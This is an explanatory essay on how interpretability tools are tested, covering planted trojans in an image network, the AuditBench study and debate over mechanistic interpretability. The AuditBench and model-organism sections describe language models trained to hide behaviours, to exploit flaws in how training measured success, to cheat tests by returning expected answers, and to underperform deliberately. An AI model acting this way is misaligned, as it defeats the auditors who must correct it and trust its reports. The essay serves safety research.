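Engineers have little use for an accurate account of a model's internals unless it helps them find a fault, predict a mistake or work out a repair. For years, few researchers checked whether their tools did any of this. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues complained that interpretability research had produced few tools that were useful in the real world, and called the state of the field largely unproductive.

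Räuker and colleagues ranked the kinds of evidence a paper can give for a method. The weakest is a person looking at a picture of a neuron and naming what it resembles. Better evidence comes from using the picture to make a prediction and checking it, for example that the neuron activates more reliably on photographs containing the object. The best comes from using the method for a practical task, such as designing an input that fools the network or editing the network to change its behaviour in a predicted way. They thought too many papers stopped at the weakest kind or showed only a few successes, often on toy models. They thought this could also steer researchers towards methods that explain only the simple parts of a network, because those parts give the clearest examples. They wanted researchers to try their methods on randomly chosen neurons and tasks, and to report how often the methods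 failed.

Real faults are hard to use as test cases because nobody has a complete list of them. Räuker and colleagues therefore favoured planting a fault in a model and measuring whether a tool helps someone find it.

### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues had already tried something similar with working data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a table of US census data from 1994. Each row described a person, and a model predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. One planted problem imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the table, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

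The models consisted of decision trees rather than neural networks, and each participant used one of two popular explanation tools. A generalised additive model (GAM) is readable by design because its prediction is a sum of curves, one for each input, and the user can look at every curve. SHAP explains an existing model by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs. It bases an input's share on the Shapley value, the average amount the input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

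In another planted problem, the table recorded education in two columns, which can make such a score misleading. Suppose either column alone raises a prediction by 10, and both together also raise it by 10. The column counted first adds 10 and the other adds 0. Averaged over both orders, each column scores 5, so education looks half as important as it is.

Kaur and colleagues gave eleven data scientists the table, a model and a tool, with questions that led towards each problem:

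| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Too few examples of errors to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided that it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

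The researchers then surveyed 197 people and gave about half of them manipulated charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two thirds of all participants thought the model was ready for use. People with the GAM read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, although the two tools explained slightly different models.

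Everyone in these studies had a tool, so Kaur and colleagues did not measure whether people would have found fewer problems without one. Their evidence suggests that people can become overconfident in a model after seeing a chart, even when the chart shows the model's fault.

### Planted trojans in an image network

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50 by training it further on altered data. For one of them, they pasted a smiley emoji into one training image in 3,000 and labelled those images "bullfrog". Adding the emoji to a new photograph then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so the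 trojans would be hard to notice from a standard accuracy test.

Four of the trojans used a pasted patch like this. Four others used a style as the trigger, such as redrawing the whole image with the look of jellybeans. For the last four, the researchers relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, without changing any pixels. One network learned, for example, to call a photograph with a fork in it a cicada. These object trojans resemble natural mistakes most closely, and they worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

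Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trojan's trigger patch, and measured how well each map marked the patch. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all. This test was easier than searching for an unknown trojan, because an engineer doing that would not have an image with the trigger in it.

They then tested nine methods that create images from scratch, seven existing ones and two of their own. For each trojan, each method made 100 pictures of what might trigger the wrong answer, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on that method's objective. For each method, a hundred people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another hundred saw pictures from all nine methods together.

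No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. Three of the four best came from research on fooling networks. One adjusts the internal numbers of an image generator until it draws a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into varied photographs. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, makes such patches and then looks for natural images that produce similar activations, because people find natural images easier to name. The fourth was a version of feature visualisation in which a small network draws the picture. The version that stores the picture as waves, the default in Lucent, was among the worst. Both versions maximise the output neuron for the same class, so how a program stores its picture can evidently determine whether a person recognises the trigger.

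Pictures of ten internal neurons that strongly supported the wrong answer helped people less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a pattern across many neurons represents the trigger, and that each neuron also adds irrelevant detail. None of the methods revealed the style trojans. People scored highest when they saw all the pictures together, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

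Real debugging is harder than this test in some ways, because an engineer has no list of eight candidates and because training on altered data tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. But twelve trojans and one type of survey are a narrow basis for rejecting a tool, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure should count against a tool.

The benchmark became a competition. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that the entries set a new record at helping online workers recognise the trojans, though doing so reliably was still difficult. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the entry that came third, a method that explains a vision model through concepts written in words, with the help of a second model trained on images and text. It reports that the method identified all four of the competition's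 secret trojans. This result suggests that a tool may work better for specialists who can follow up its clues than for people who only see its pictures.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams examine a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training measured success, and three of the teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an agent investigate them.

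Each model is a version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 trained to show one of 14 behaviours. One flatters the user, one invents citations about AI safety, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example chats that show it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had appeared.

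The models often revealed their behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide this information. They taught some models only to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and trained others with KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways to create each one and two ways to hide it gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

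| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only text. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces its reply to begin with words the investigator chose. These techniques helped only when another language model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

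Five tools used the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and then given the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on chats, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

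A sparse autoencoder did help with one model that was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on its own and in 8 with the autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But other tools helped more. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with two of the text-based tools. This was also one of the twelve models on which the researchers had tuned their tools. None of the five internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies.

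Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce a good clue without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the model more honest, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

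The comparison was not quite even. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle examined activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the best text-based tools generated new prompts and accepted hints from the agent. General prompts may not activate the features involved in a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, such as when the conversation turns to legislation. The results therefore compare finished tools and don't show how much useful information the activations contain. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same clues.

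### How the test models were made

How the researchers trained a model affected the share of behaviours the agent found more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. In models trained on chats and then with KTO, it found 22.2%. On those models, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chatting alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The leading tool's overall score also depends on the mix of models. Text completion reached 86.6% on one group of document-trained models, perhaps because continuing raw text closely resembles their training.

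*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour in order to study it. Wang and colleagues point out that the makers of these models usually check that the behaviour is present, but don't always check whether the training has damaged the rest of the model. One published set of small models learned to decide whether to buy a car by following a hidden rule. The training also taught some of them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and they no longer gave a reason when asked. An auditor would then find it harder to discover the rule by chatting with them, but only because the training had damaged their ability to explain their answers.

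Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The models had originally been trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce target answers, which reduced the quality of their chat to 86% of the score of the model before fine-tuning. Retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens also tended to become more useful for finding the rule in models whose general abilities improved most. In another set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore do badly on a benchmark partly because the test models are damaged.

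Training can also make a test too easy, because narrow training often leaves traces of its subject in the activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which an agent compared activations from before and after such training and identified the subject significantly more accurately than it could by prompting. This is a clear success for an internal tool, but it may not carry over to models whose faults developed gradually throughout training.

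To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues blend the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

Blending a model's original and trained weights keeps a fraction, q, of the change made by training. If a weight rose from 1.0 to 1.5, setting q to 0.8 gives 1.4. At that setting, one medical model kept almost all of its bias towards recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients. When q was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak for the study. Blending towards the original weights also recovered much of the medical accuracy the model had lost.

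Wang and colleagues then had an agent search 163 medical models for a planted bias involving the patient's race, gender or age. It found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the age results slightly worse. Without internal tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

They conclude that their checks on a model predict how visible its bias will be, but the results support this only loosely. Among the models with racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the models with gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality. These are correlations in opposite directions, so an engineer could not use the checks to correct a tool's score.

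### Is complete understanding worth pursuing?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the goal is at fault, not just the tools. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The behaviour of such systems comes from a vast number of weak interactions, so studying the parts may explain little about the whole. They also argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind would fill about a paragraph. If such an explanation were complete, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. If it is incomplete, it probably omits the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

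The argument from size is a strong objection to describing a model completely but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. Although the circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small does not summarise the whole model, researchers used it to predict when the model would choose the wrong name. The warning about unusual cases still applies to these partial explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

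Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples are too sweeping. For example, they write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised parts of a network, but this was true of only some methods.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe one important piece of evidence in two ways. They first report that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, but later say that it deprioritised sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. The narrower description fits better with Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope 2 that December. In the DeepMind test they cite, sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a simple baseline that also reads the model's activations. The result therefore supports using a probe when labelled examples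 are available, but it does not justify ignoring the model's internals.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which works with broad patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens traits such as honesty. They say it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Honesty steering, one such method, was the least successful tool in *AuditBench*. This doesn't refute their claim, because making a model more honest is a different task from finding its hidden behaviour. But methods that work with broad patterns need the same practical tests as those that examine individual parts.

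Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which aims at safety measures and judges progress on substitute tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims at complete understanding. The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that its tests can show that a promising method fails. Without the trojan test, engineers would have had little reason to suspect that a standard form of feature visualisation revealed triggers so poorly. The usual objection is that a substitute task may not resemble the real one. *AuditBench* supports this, because the training method alone changed the average success rate from 22% to 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many different kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind a dangerous future model would resemble.

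Supporters of the ambitious approach worry instead that a model might conceal its faults whenever someone tests it. Someone who understood the model's computation could predict what it would do in situations that nobody had tried. Räuker and colleagues, despite their complaints about the field, called such understanding an ambitious but potentially very valuable goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 for more work on it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

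The success of text-based tools in *AuditBench* only partly answers this worry, because its models had learned to deny their behaviours but still displayed them under the right conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a separate 2025 exercise, human teams with access only to models' text could not identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests. This suggests that auditors will sometimes need other evidence, though not necessarily a complete account of the model.

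The stronger objection to the ambitious approach is the amount of work it takes. Its clearest successes so far have involved small models, narrow tasks and long work by experts. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial understanding might create false confidence and that the approach might take resources from other safety work. Researchers could make a convincing case for the effort if they found a serious fault by studying a model's internals and would otherwise have missed it. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that interpretability tools had identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. Tests with planted faults don't count as such cases, because someone already knows about the faults.
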